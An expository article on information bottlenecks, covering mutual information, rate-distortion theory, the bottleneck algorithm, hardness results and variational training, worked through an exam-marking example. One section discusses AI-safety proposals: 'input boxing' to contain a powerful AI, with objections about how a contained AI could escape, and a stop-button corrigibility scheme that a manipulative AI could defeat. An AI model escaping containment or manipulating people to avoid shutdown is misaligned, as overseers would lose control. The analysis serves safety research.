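# Information bottlenecks as a way to restrict what AI components can learn from their inputs

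## What is an information bottleneck meant to keep from a component?

An information bottleneck is a layer or interface between an input and a later part of a system that passes on only a compressed message, which contains less information than the full input. In machine learning, the term goes back to a 1999 paper by Naftali Tishby and colleagues, who wanted to compress data while keeping whatever helps with a chosen prediction. People who work on privacy and AI safety have since used the idea for a different purpose, which is to limit what a component can find out.

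Suppose an examination board uses a language model to mark short answers, and wants the marks to depend on the answers and not on who wrote them. The input, X, is the whole submission, with the text, the candidate's name, the school and the time of upload. An encoder turns X into a message, Z, and the marking model, which is the receiver, gets only Z. The receiver must predict the task variable, Y, which is whether the answer is correct. The candidate's identity is the unwanted variable, S.

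The simplest encoder deletes the candidate's name. That may do little to hide who the candidate is, since spelling habits, pet phrases and regular midnight uploads can all point to the same person. Determining how strongly they do so requires a measure.

### Counting what gets through

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable S whose values s have probabilities p(s), it is H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). With eight equally likely candidates, the entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining candidates, always identify the right one. If one candidate sends in half of all submissions and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits, because the sender is easier to guess.

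Mutual information is how much of that uncertainty a second variable removes: I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z), where H(S|Z) is the average uncertainty about S that remains after learning Z. Suppose the eight candidates come from two schools, four from each, and the message contains a spelling that only one of the schools teaches. Four candidates remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, so the message carries 1 bit about the candidate. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent. The mutual information between the message and the whole input, I(X;Z), is the rate.

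Because this measure is an average, a low value does not rule out full exposure in some submissions. An encoder that exposes the candidate completely in one submission out of ten, and reveals nothing in the other nine, leaks only 0.3 bits on average.

An information bottleneck can limit what a receiver learns by restricting only the message, because of the data-processing inequality. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) states the inequality for a chain of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. No function of the data can contain more information about a target than the data already did. If the message gives the marking model the candidate's school and nothing more, then no computation on that message yields more than 1 bit about the candidate, and the best guess at a name is right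 one time in four. This holds however intelligent the receiver is, which is why the approach attracts people who worry about highly intelligent receivers.

The inequality applies only if the chain is intact. If the marking model also receives a seating plan that places this candidate in seat 3 of 4 at an unnamed school, the plan supplies 2 bits and the message supplies the remaining one, which together identify the candidate.

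The information a component can use also depends on its computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that counts only what a given family of models can extract. By this measure, computation can "create usable information", as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. The new measure can therefore violate the data processing inequality, although Shannon's measure still obeys it. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), such processing adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable. In the examination board's case, a message that holds the candidate's name in a fixed code is a complete leak in Shannon's sense, even if today's marking model cannot read the code.

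### Three aims that come apart

Designers may use an information bottleneck to limit how much information reaches a component, to withhold one particular fact from it, or to withhold everything irrelevant to its task. A message can meet any one of these goals without meeting the other two.

A limit on the amount of information caps the rate, I(X;Z) ≤ R, but does not restrict which information gets through. Under a 3-bit cap, an encoder could use all three bits on the candidate's identity and none on the answer. The case for a cap is strongest where nobody can list in advance what should stay hidden. In *Variational Leakage*, Atashin, Razeghi and colleagues (2021) consider someone who releases data after hiding one attribute, such as gender, while the adversary wants another, such as identity or facial emotion. They start from the equation I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S), where S is the adversary's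 target. A designer who does not know S cannot control the last term but can reduce the rate. Because the last term is never negative, the leak about any possible S cannot exceed the rate. With a 1-bit cap, at least 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty about the candidate remain. But the same cap also limits what the receiver can learn about the answer.

Excluding a sensitive variable S from a message Z means requiring I(S;Z) = 0, so that the message carries no information about S. Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, treat this requirement as separate from the cap on rate and look for the message that meets both constraints and has the most information about the task. They argue that when the data are correlated with sensitive attributes, controlling rate and relevance alone is not enough to prevent disclosure. A constant message always meets both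 constraints but is useless, so the data must satisfy a further condition to guarantee that a useful private message exists. They also define a critical rate, above which loosening the cap brings no further gain because only the privacy constraint still limits usefulness. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks CLUB*, also separate rate from privacy, for a data owner who sends a cleaned-up version of the data to a service provider. Their model has one term for complexity (the rate), one for leakage about S and one for utility. The leakage term doesn't limit the message's length, so a message could be thousands of bits long and still contain no information about S.

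The most ambitious aim is to exclude everything the task does not need. Achille and Soatto define a message as sufficient if it keeps all the information the input has about the task, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), and as minimal if it has the lowest rate among the sufficient ones. If the submission settles whether the answer is correct, one minimal sufficient message is a single symbol for right or wrong. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) describes a strict form of minimality in which the task variable fully determines the message.

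Under some conditions a low rate does secure this. Take a nuisance N, meaning something that affects the input but is statistically independent of the task, such as the colour of the ink. Achille and Soatto prove that for any sufficient message

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The message Z depends on the task variable Y and the nuisance N only through the input X, so its rate is at least I(Z;Y,N), the information it holds about the two together. This equals I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Because N and Y are independent, the second term is at least I(Z;Y), which equals I(X;Y) for a sufficient message. I(Z;N) is therefore at most the rate minus I(X;Y). If the task needs 1 bit and the message carries 1.2, at most 0.2 bits can concern the ink, the time of day, or any other nuisance, including ones nobody thought of.

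The candidate's identity, though, is probably not a nuisance in this sense. Suppose candidates from one school get 90% of answers right and candidates from the other get 10% right. The right-or-wrong symbol then carries about 0.53 bits about the school, even though no shorter message would be enough for the task. An encoder can discard everything irrelevant to the task and still reveal something about S, because the information required for the task is correlated with S.

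These differences determine which measurements are relevant. Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are separate models trained to recover a variable from the message.

| Aim | Condition | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the amount | I(X;Z) ≤ R | A valid upper bound on the rate, or a channel physically too narrow for more | Recovery of more than R bits about the input from the message |
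| Exclude one named variable | I(S;Z) = 0 | A proof of independence; failure of strong probes for S is weaker support | A probe that predicts S better than one could without the message |
| Exclude everything the task does not need | Z is sufficient, with the lowest possible rate | No loss on the task, together with a rate close to I(X;Y) | A probe that recovers a nuisance, where the input settles Y |

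High task accuracy alone supports none of the three, because a receiver can mark perfectly even when it can see the candidate's name.

### Who decides what the message contains

Some bottlenecks are fixed by design. For example, the board could pass on only which of four boxes the candidate ticked. The message would then hold at most 2 bits per question, regardless of what the candidate did or how the marking model changed. Anyone can check such a rule before the first submission arrives. But designers can write rules only for things they know how to describe. Achille and Soatto make this point about image networks, where convolution and pooling layers make a network insensitive to small local shifts by design, but the network has to learn to ignore more complex variation peculiar to a dataset through training. In the examination case, nobody knows how to write a rule that removes a candidate's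 style from an essay and leaves the argument untouched.

So people train the encoder instead. A neural network maps the submission to a message, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower some loss, perhaps with a penalty on the rate. The data and the loss then determine what the message leaves out, and designers have to find out afterwards what that is. Many systems mix the two approaches. If designers allow the message only four values but let training determine what the values mean, the 2-bit limit is as firm as before, but the choice of which 2 bits to send is learned. Concept bottleneck models are also a mixture, because people name the intermediate quantities and training fills in their values. So are the compressed reward models that score a language model's output.

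How the receiver was produced also matters. Training an encoder and receiver together on one loss adapts them to each other, and the message can become a private code that nobody designed. If using S lowers the loss, training will tend to preserve S in the message and produce a receiver that uses it. Otherwise, the receiver may ignore S, but this is poor evidence that the message doesn't contain S, because the receiver was never trained to extract it.

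A receiver trained separately is a harder test. In the set-up of Atashin and colleagues, the data owner trains the encoder, then fixes it and makes it public. The adversary can't influence the encoder, but collects messages with known values of S and trains a new network to infer S, which the owner wanted to hide. The data-processing inequality covers both kinds of receiver, so a limit on I(S;Z) protects against either. If the component merely doesn't use S, the protection lasts only until someone replaces or retrains it.

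### Two proposals from AI safety forums

The first proposal, input boxing, would contain a powerful AI by restricting what it can learn about the outside world, whereas most schemes for "boxing" an AI restrict what it can do or say. Input boxing assumes that the AI draws every possible inference from the information it has, so any further information must come from its sensors. If escape requires some minimum number of bits about the surroundings and the AI has fewer, it cannot escape, however clever it is. A result in control theory supports this argument by showing that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system.

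Of the three aims, this is the cap on the amount of information, and the main objection is that some bits make far more possible than others. For example, a channel might be able to transmit a million bits but open only to a random 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through in expectation, while one that learns those 50 bits gets a million through. Defenders reply that a password is valuable only because it gives access to further information, which the box would also restrict. This reply seems to me to assume too easily that the danger comes from information entering the agent. In the example, the million bits go from the agent into the world, so a cap on later inputs does nothing to reduce them. There are also practical doubts, since even a crude camera may pick up traces of nearby voices or magnetic fields, and present-day models have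 already absorbed enormous amounts of training data.

The second proposal, a forum post titled *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, uses the word "bottleneck" more loosely and contains no compression layer. It concerns corrigible AI systems, meaning ones that let people correct them or switch them off. Its author had earlier suggested training an AI in simulated situations where the designers set whether people want to stop it. The utility function is U = B_s + V_f, where B_s rewards the AI for shutting down when people want it stopped and V_f rewards ordinary work when they do not. Nothing the AI does can change what people want in these simulations, so training gives it no reason to manipulate them.

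The objection came from a commenter, So8res, in the discussion under *Stop button towards a causal solution*. In the real world, nobody sets what people want by decree, and people react to what the AI does. An AI that could detect this would be "way out-of-distribution", in circumstances unlike any it trained on, and the guarantees from training would no longer hold. The author replied that a stop button creates an information bottleneck. The AI shuts down at the first sign that people want it to, so only a few bits of evidence about their reactions ever reach it.

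The author concedes that this answer does not cover richer forms of control. Consider an AI that orders food for a meetup and should adjust to complaints. Suppose people repeatedly complain just after it makes a suggestion. In training, this pattern would arise only by coincidence and would be exponentially rare, so a policy that responded badly to it would lose almost nothing in its training score. Continuous feedback becomes "a steady leak of information". The author rejects two remedies. Scoring the AI on its worst case is likely to focus on extreme and unhelpful cases, and making the simulated reactions more realistic tends to give the AI some control over them.

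Both proposals offer arguments but no experiments. Whether they work also depends on the total information an AI accumulates, which a cap on each message does not limit. For example, a channel that carries one bit a day can deliver 365 bits in a year.

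## How few bits does a task need, according to rate-distortion theory?

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It asks how short a message can be if the receiver tolerates some error. Claude Shannon's answer requires a definition of error first. A distortion function d(x,z) assigns a cost to representing the input x by the message z, and the rate-distortion function is the lowest rate any encoder can reach while keeping the average cost at or below D:

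R(D) = min I(X;Z), over all encoders p(z|x) with average distortion at most D.

An encoder here is a table of probabilities, so it may be noisy and send different messages for the same input.

The answer depends heavily on the chosen distortion measure. In a simplified version of the examination board example, each submission consists of two independent fair bits. A is whether the candidate ticked the right box, and N is whether the ink is blue or black. The task variable Y is the mark an examiner recorded. Examiners sometimes make mistakes, so Y is A flipped with probability 0.1. The ink colour doesn't affect the mark.

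Suppose the board picks an obvious distortion measure, the share of the two bits that the receiver reconstructs wrongly. The rate-distortion function at distortion D is then 2(1 − h(D)), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. At a rate of 1 bit, the lowest achievable error is about 11%, and the best encoder reaches it by using half a bit for the answer and half a bit for the ink. That message carries 0.303 bits about the mark. Sending A alone also uses 1 bit and carries 0.531 bits about the mark, which is everything the submission contains about it. But this does much worse on the board's measure, because the receiver has to guess the ink and gets 25% of the bits wrong.

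Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, saw the need to choose a distortion function as the main weakness of rate-distortion theory, because "an arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection". Their example is speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the words. But nobody can write down the correct distortion function for sound, because what matters in a recording depends on the listener's auditory system and on what the listener heard early in life. It also depends on the purpose, since identifying the speaker requires information about the voice that a transcript leaves out.

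### Distortion as lost information

Their solution was to specify relevance through a second variable. The designer supplies Y, together with the joint distribution p(x,y), and looks for the encoder that minimises

I(X;Z) − λ I(Z;Y).

The first term is the rate, and the second rewards information about the task. At λ = 0, the best encoder sends the same message for every input, and as λ grows, it sends more detail. Tishby and his co-authors wrote β for λ. Most later papers instead maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), which is the same objective with β = 1/λ, so a larger β means more compression.

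According to *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020), information theorists studied the underlying problem from the 1970s as a tool for proving impossibility results, and Wyner and Ziv solved the case of two binary variables. The 1999 paper turned the problem into a method for analysing data.

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a condition that every optimal encoder satisfies:

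p(z|x) = p(z) · 2^(−λ D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / K(x),

where K(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D[p‖q] = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ. It compares what the full input implies about the mark with what the message implies. Shannon's problem has a solution of exactly the same form, with d(x,z) in the place of D. The divergence therefore acts as the distortion function, although Tishby and colleagues never assumed it.

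Its average over inputs and messages equals I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information about the task that the message loses. In the example:

| Message | Rate, I(X;Z) | Kept about the mark, I(Z;Y) | Lost (average divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| A with 10% noise | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| A | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| The whole submission | 2 | 0.531 | 0 |

The second row follows from a formula in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020). If the examiner flips A with probability p and the encoder flips it with probability q, the rate is 1 − h(q) bits and the message carries 1 − h(p(1−q) + q(1−p)) bits about the mark. When p and q are both 0.1, the message and the mark disagree 18% of the time.

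These numbers also measure how well the receiver can predict the mark. Suppose the receiver assigns a probability to each possible mark, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. With no message, it assigns 50% to each mark and its loss is 1 bit. With A, it assigns 90% to the likelier mark and its average loss is 0.469 bits, which is 0.531 bits less than with no message. Zaidi and colleagues describe the bottleneck problem as compression under this log-loss, by an encoder that sees X but not the variable the receiver must predict.

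That restriction explains why the task needs 1 bit although the submission contains only 0.531 bits about the mark. The encoder's input doesn't show whether the examiner slipped, so the encoder must send all of A to keep all 0.531 bits. When labels are noisy, a rate above I(X;Y) therefore doesn't prove that the encoder is wasting bits.

The noisy version of A is still a single yes-or-no symbol, so writing it down takes a full bit. The board could get down to about 0.531 bits per submission only by encoding long batches together. Asoodeh and Calmon point out that, in general, mutual information is justified mainly for many independent samples, and they study alternative measures that are meaningful for a single sample.

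### Finding the encoder

The condition above does not give the encoder directly, because p(z) and p(y|z) on the right-hand side depend on the encoder on the left. In Shannon's version, where the distortion is fixed, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm deals with this by computing p(z) from the encoder, then the encoder from p(z), and repeating. It converges to a unique minimum. The bottleneck algorithm adds an update for what each message implies about the task:

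1. Choose a number of message symbols, a value of λ and a starting encoder p(z|x).
2. Compute how often each symbol occurs, p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x).
3. Compute what each symbol implies about the task, p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|z), with p(x|z) from Bayes' rule.
4. Recompute the encoder from the condition above.
5. Return to step 2 until nothing changes.

The example starts with a poor two-symbol encoder. It sends symbol 1 with probability 0.9 for a right answer in blue ink, 0.6 for a right answer in black, 0.4 for a wrong answer in blue and 0.1 for a wrong answer in black. The message leaks 0.066 bits about the ink color. Given symbol 1, the answer is right with probability 0.75, and the recorded mark is "correct" with probability 0.70.

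Step 4 then removes all information about the ink in a single pass. Right answers in blue and black imply the same odds for the mark, so their divergences from each symbol are equal and the formula gives them identical rows in the new encoder. The rest of the encoder takes longer to settle. With λ at about 1.81, the chance of sending the wrong symbol for A falls from 25% to 23%, 20% and 18% in the first three passes and eventually reaches 10%, as in the second row of the table. An early response to the method, *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, notes that the original paper does not address how fast the algorithm converges.

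The amount of noise depends on λ. When λ is below about 1.56 (β above 0.64), the best message is a constant, because even at the lowest rates each bit of rate gives at most 0.64 bits of information about the mark. As λ rises above 1.56, the noise shrinks steadily, and it vanishes only as λ goes to infinity.

The algorithm's result also depends on where it starts. If the first encoder ignores the submission, every symbol implies the same odds for the mark, so the updates leave the encoder unchanged at every λ, even when better messages exist.

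### What a minimal sufficient message leaves out

A message keeps all the input's information about Y if it distinguishes inputs with different p(y|x). Grouping together all inputs with the same p(y|x) therefore gives a minimal sufficient message. In the example, the two groups are right answers and wrong answers, which is why a single pass removes the ink.

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, explains the bottleneck as a relaxation of this idea. Most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics, so Tishby's group allowed the encoder to be random and to keep only part of I(X;Y). The claim about most distributions seems slightly overstated for a finite table of probabilities, since the grouping always exists. But if every input implies slightly different odds, each group contains a single input and the message is the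 whole input.

Suppose the example changes slightly, so that the examiner mismarks 10% of blue scripts and 11% of black ones. The ink is still independent of the mark, since half the scripts in either colour get a "correct". But each of the four kinds of submission now gives different odds of a "correct", so a sufficient message has to distinguish all four, including by ink. Sending A alone would lose only about 0.0002 bits about the mark. Keeping those 0.0002 bits reveals a full bit about the ink, so a designer who wants to remove nuisances should give them up.

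This is why *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) lists sufficiency, minimality and invariance as separate requirements. Invariance means I(Z;N) = 0, so the message Z may vary from one submission to the next as long as it carries no information about the nuisance N.

What connects minimality to invariance is the nuisance bound of Achille and Soatto. For sufficient messages, it limits the leak about a nuisance to the rate minus I(X;Y). A more general form needs no sufficiency. For any message computed from X, and any N independent of Y,

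I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

Every step of the proof for sufficient messages also works here except the last, which replaces I(Z;Y) with I(X;Y). The bound is a reason to compress, because each bit of rate removed without loss to the task lowers the maximum information the message can carry about any nuisance.

With noisy labels, this upper bound on the leak can be far too high. Sending A costs 1 bit and keeps 0.531 bits about the mark, so the bound allows a leak of 0.469 bits about the ink, though the true leak is zero. Those 0.469 bits are the information A adds once the mark is known, namely whether the examiner slipped. Achille and Soatto also prove that, for a discrete task variable, the input is always a function of Y and some nuisance independent of Y. Here the nuisance is the slip together with the ink, and the bound does not separate the two. An auditor who measured only the rate and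 the accuracy could not rule out a leak of nearly half a bit about the ink.

The bound also says nothing about unwanted variables that are correlated with the task, such as the candidate's school.

### When the input settles the label

Suppose the examiner never makes a mistake, so that Y = A. Sending A takes 1 bit and preserves 1 bit of information about Y, so the bound on the leak is zero and provably no information about the ink gets through. But in this case the usual objective no longer works for choosing how much to compress.

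A message can't carry more bits about the mark than its rate, or more than the 1 bit of uncertainty in the mark. An encoder can reach both limits by sending A with probability r and a blank otherwise, which has a rate of r bits and keeps r bits about the mark. The trade-off curve, which plots the most information about the task available at each rate, therefore rises in a straight line from zero until the rate reaches 1 bit, then stays flat.

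Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, showed how a straight-line climb affects the objective I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). Along the climb, I(Z;Y) equals the rate r, so the score is (1 − β)r. For every β between 0 and 1, the best choice is therefore the full bit, and a designer who raises β from 0.1 to 0.9 gets no extra compression. At β = 1 every point on the climb scores zero, and above 1 the best choice is a constant message, which carries no information. In the noisy version of the example, the curve bends and each point on it has its own slope, so different values of β can select intermediate rates.

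Their remedy is to square the rate:

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)².

On the rising part of the curve, the score is r − βr², which peaks at r = 1/(2β) if β is at least one half. The peak is at half a bit when β = 1 and a quarter of a bit when β = 2. The same method works for any trade-off curve, because squaring the rate makes the penalty for each additional bit grow with the rate, so only one point on the curve maximizes the score.

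They tested both objectives on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using a network whose message was the noisy activity of two units. The usual objective found only three kinds of solution:

- an uncompressed message, with a rate of about 8 nats (11.5 bits);
- a message with ten tight clusters, one per digit, at about 3.3 bits;
- a total collapse into one cluster.

The collapse occurred at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the predicted 1, which the paper attributes to practical details of the optimisation. The squared objective reached intermediate points, with ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

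The corner is the right target for a designer who wants a component to discard nuisances and keep the task intact, and Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that the usual objective finds it whatever the value of β. The failure affects designers who want to go further and give up some accuracy for less exposure, because they can't control that trade-off by adjusting β.

Even when β properly controls how much information gets through, the objective doesn't determine which information that is. The encoder that sends A half the time and a blank otherwise is optimal at half a bit, although it reveals the answer completely in half of all cases. In one MNIST solution with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same β produced different groupings. Since the digits are about equally common, any split into groups of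 eight, one and one scores nearly the same.

Kolchinsky's group believe that many if not most real classification problems are deterministic in this sense. Nearly deterministic labels cause approximately the same problems. Even a noisy task usually looks deterministic in its training set, because each photograph or essay appears once, with one label. If we measure task information on such a set, a message that keeps all of it has to reproduce the labelling errors as well as the correct labels.

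### How hard is the best message to find?

The iterative algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) proved in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that finding the best solution is NP-hard in general. A fast algorithm that always found it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

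Their proof starts from one of those problems, deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to each other (a clique). They enlarge the network so that every link belongs to a known clique of k − 1 points. X is a random link with a direction, and Y is one of its two ends, picked at random. One encoder names the known clique that contains the link. If the original network contains a clique of k points, a higher score is possible with a second encoder that sometimes reports only that the link lies in the k-point clique. Otherwise, no encoder scores higher than the first. Anyone who could compute the best achievable score precisely enough could therefore tell whether the k-point clique exists.

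The result covers both the problem with a fixed rate budget and the version with a penalty, for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. It also shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within 1/(96·n^(1+α)) bits of the optimum for a given budget, where n is the number of possible inputs and α is any fixed positive number. With a thousand inputs, that is roughly a hundred-thousandth of a bit. An examination board would accept a much cruder approximation, and the theorem does not show that a cruder one is hard to find.

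It is also a worst-case result, and some cases are easy. Bruno and Vaccaro list several with exact solutions, including deterministic labels, jointly Gaussian variables and the symmetric binary case used here. The minimal sufficient message is also easy to find from the full table of probabilities, by grouping inputs that have the same p(y|x). The hard part is the middle of the curve, where finding the best encoder means choosing which relevant information to discard.

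In practice, a designer restricting a component generally cannot certify that a message is the best one for its rate. If a trained message still contains a nuisance, the search may have failed even though the objective was sound. The nuisance bound still holds, because it applies to every message, not only to optimal ones.

In a related problem, the privacy funnel, the goal is to find a message that reveals at least a set amount about X while leaking as little as possible about a sensitive variable. Bruno and Vaccaro show that this problem is NP-hard too, so specifying the sensitive variable does not make the search easy.

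### How many symbols are enough?

Before running the algorithm, the user must choose how many different messages the encoder may send. A standard argument shows that one more than the number of possible inputs is always enough, and Asoodeh and Calmon showed that the number of inputs itself is enough. This limit is useful for the four possible submissions in the example but not for photographs, because the encoder's table would need a row for every possible photograph and an equal number of columns.

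Hirche and Winter, in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, replaced this with a limit that depends on the labels and not on the inputs. Their idea is to group inputs whose odds for Y are almost the same. If every input's odds lie within a distance ε of its group's representative, then the grouped data have nearly the same trade-off curve as the originals. At most (2/ε)^|Y| groups are necessary, where |Y| is the number of labels. The loss in I(Z;Y) at any given rate is at most

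2ε log₂|Y| + (1 + 2ε) h(2ε/(1 + 2ε)).

For a yes-or-no mark and ε = 0.01, this guarantees a loss of no more than 0.16 bits with 40,000 symbols, however large the submissions are. That is far more symbols than needed, because the probability of a yes is a single number between 0 and 1, and 50 evenly spaced values come within 0.01 of any such number. The guarantee still allows a loss of nearly a third of the 0.531 bits available in the example. With ten labels, the formula gives about 10²³ symbols.

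The result is most useful when labels are deterministic. One symbol per label is then enough to avoid any loss, so ten symbols suffice for the ten digits however detailed the images are. If a few inputs occur with conflicting labels, Hirche and Winter's result requires only one additional symbol for each of those inputs. In the noisy examiner example, two symbols also lose nothing, because the four submissions imply only two different sets of odds.

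Using a small set of symbols makes the search for an encoder smaller, though Bruno and Vaccaro's theorem still applies to the general problem. It also caps the rate, at 1 bit for two symbols, even if the search finds a poor encoder. When the labels are deterministic, a designer can therefore impose the tightest cap the task allows without, in principle, losing any accuracy.

All of these results assume that the joint distribution p(x,y) is known, including the probability of each label y given each input x. For essays or photographs, people have only a sample of labelled cases, so practical methods such as the variational information bottleneck train a neural network as the encoder and replace the exact rate with an upper bound.

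## How is a bottleneck trained into a neural network?

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, turned Tishby's objective into a loss that ordinary neural network training can minimise. They called the method the variational information bottleneck, or VIB. For the examination board, one training step would go like this:

1. The encoder network reads a submission x and outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each number in the message.
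2. For each of these numbers, the program draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε.
3. The receiver, a second network, reads z and gives a probability q(y|z) to each possible mark.
4. The program computes the loss, −log₂ q(y|z) + β · D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].
5. The optimiser adjusts the weights of both networks to lower the average loss over a batch of submissions.

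Here p(z|x) is the distribution of messages that one submission can produce, and r(z) is a reference distribution that is the same for every submission. Alemi and colleagues fixed r(z) as a standard normal distribution in each dimension.

The noise is needed because a real number without noise could encode the whole submission in its decimal places. Writing the message as μ + σε keeps the randomness separate from the weights, so the optimiser can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss. When β is close to zero, training tends to shrink σ towards zero, and the bottleneck nearly disappears.

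### Why the loss consists of two bounds

The rate is the average divergence between p(z|x) and p(z), the distribution of messages over all submissions. Calculating p(z) would mean averaging the encoder's output over every possible submission, so VIB puts r(z) in its place. The effect of the substitution follows from splitting a logarithm:

log₂ [p(z|x)/r(z)] = log₂ [p(z|x)/p(z)] + log₂ [p(z)/r(z)].

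Averaging both sides over submissions and messages gives

average penalty = I(X;Z) + D[p(z) ‖ r(z)].

A divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is at least the rate, whatever reference the designer picks.

The prediction loss works in a similar way. The receiver's probabilities q(y|z) stand in for the true ones, p(y|z), and the average loss is H(Y|Z) plus the average divergence between the two. It is therefore at least H(Y|Z), which gives

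I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average prediction loss.

Training can ignore H(Y), which depends only on the marks. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) combines the two results to show that the VIB loss is never below H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z). The loss equals that value only if the receiver's probabilities are exactly right and the reference matches the actual distribution of messages.

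### The penalty for a message of one number

For a Gaussian message and a standard normal reference, the penalty has a closed form. The difference between the two log-densities, in natural logarithms, is −ln σ − (z−μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2. The average of (z−μ)² is σ² and the average of z² is μ² + σ², so the divergence in bits is

D = (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2).

If the message consists of several numbers with independent noise, their penalties add up.

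| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.721 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.180 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.329 |

Suppose half the answers are right, the examiner never makes a mistake, and the encoder sends a mean of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, with σ = 0.5. The penalty is 1.180 bits for every submission. Numerical integration gives a true rate of 0.913 bits. The remaining 0.267 bits come from the mismatch between the actual messages, which cluster around +1 and −1, and the reference distribution, which has a single peak at zero.

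The prediction bound is also loose if the receiver is crude. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to "correct" whenever z is positive and 90% to "incorrect" otherwise. The sign of z is misleading 2.3% of the time, so the average loss is 0.224 bits. This proves that the message carries at least 0.776 bits about the mark, though it actually carries 0.913.

The mismatch affects training as well as measurement. The optimiser can lower the penalty by cutting the rate or by making the messages look more like the reference. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) describes the mismatch as an extra, uncontrolled form of regularisation, and cites earlier work in which effects of this kind could dominate performance. An improvement under VIB is therefore hard to attribute to compression alone.

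The penalty reaches zero only if every submission gets μ = 0 and σ = 1. The message then carries no information about the submission, a failure researchers call collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) studies collapse in autoencoders with Gaussian messages. It shows that if the messages as a whole match the reference, a dimension carries about −log₂ σ bits, which is 1 bit at σ = 0.5, 0.15 bits at σ = 0.9 and none at σ = 1.

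### The original experiments and later re-tests

Alemi and colleagues first tried VIB on MNIST, with messages of 256 numbers. VIB at β = 0.001 misclassified 1.13% of the test digits, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of similar design. The best of the other regularisation methods in their comparison had reached 1.17% in earlier work.

With very small β, the network overfitted. The error rose sharply above β ≈ 0.01, where the rate fell below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the message could no longer distinguish the ten digits. Intermediate values of β gave the best results, at rates that the penalty estimated as roughly 10 to 100 bits. The digit accounts for at most 3.3 of those bits, so Achille and Soatto's bound would still allow about 7 bits or more about nuisances such as handwriting style. The true rates may have been lower, since the penalty overstates them.

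They also trained a version with only two numbers per message, so that they could plot the messages. As β rose, each image's messages spread over a larger region, until it overlapped the regions for other images of the same digit. At a still higher β, the regions for different digits merged too. They argued that at intermediate values an outsider would struggle to tell which image a message came from. This is a plausible reading of the plot, but a probe would have been a better test.

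"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" tests VIB on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in a thousand classes, using features from an already trained network. Accuracy was 80.12% at a rate of about 45 bits. With no penalty on the rate, accuracy was 78.87% and the rate was over 10,000 bits.

The result that attracted the most attention was robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. One strong attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary MNIST networks to 0%, while VIB networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. But some of the robustness remained even as β approached zero. Alemi and colleagues attributed that part to the mathematical form of a noisy encoder with a simple classifier, rather than to compression.

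Later tests were less favourable. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, attacked VIB networks on MNIST from different random starting points, and with enough restarts accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that the networks had mostly made gradients unreliable for the attacker, and that earlier work had overestimated their robustness. On ImageNet, Alemi's group had found that VIB resisted 13 of 30 attempts to make it classify a photograph as a "soccer ball". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, ran the same type of attack against VIB on 200 photographs with random target classes, and it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at every β they tried. When β was high, VIB did resist another attack, which limits the largest change to any pixel.

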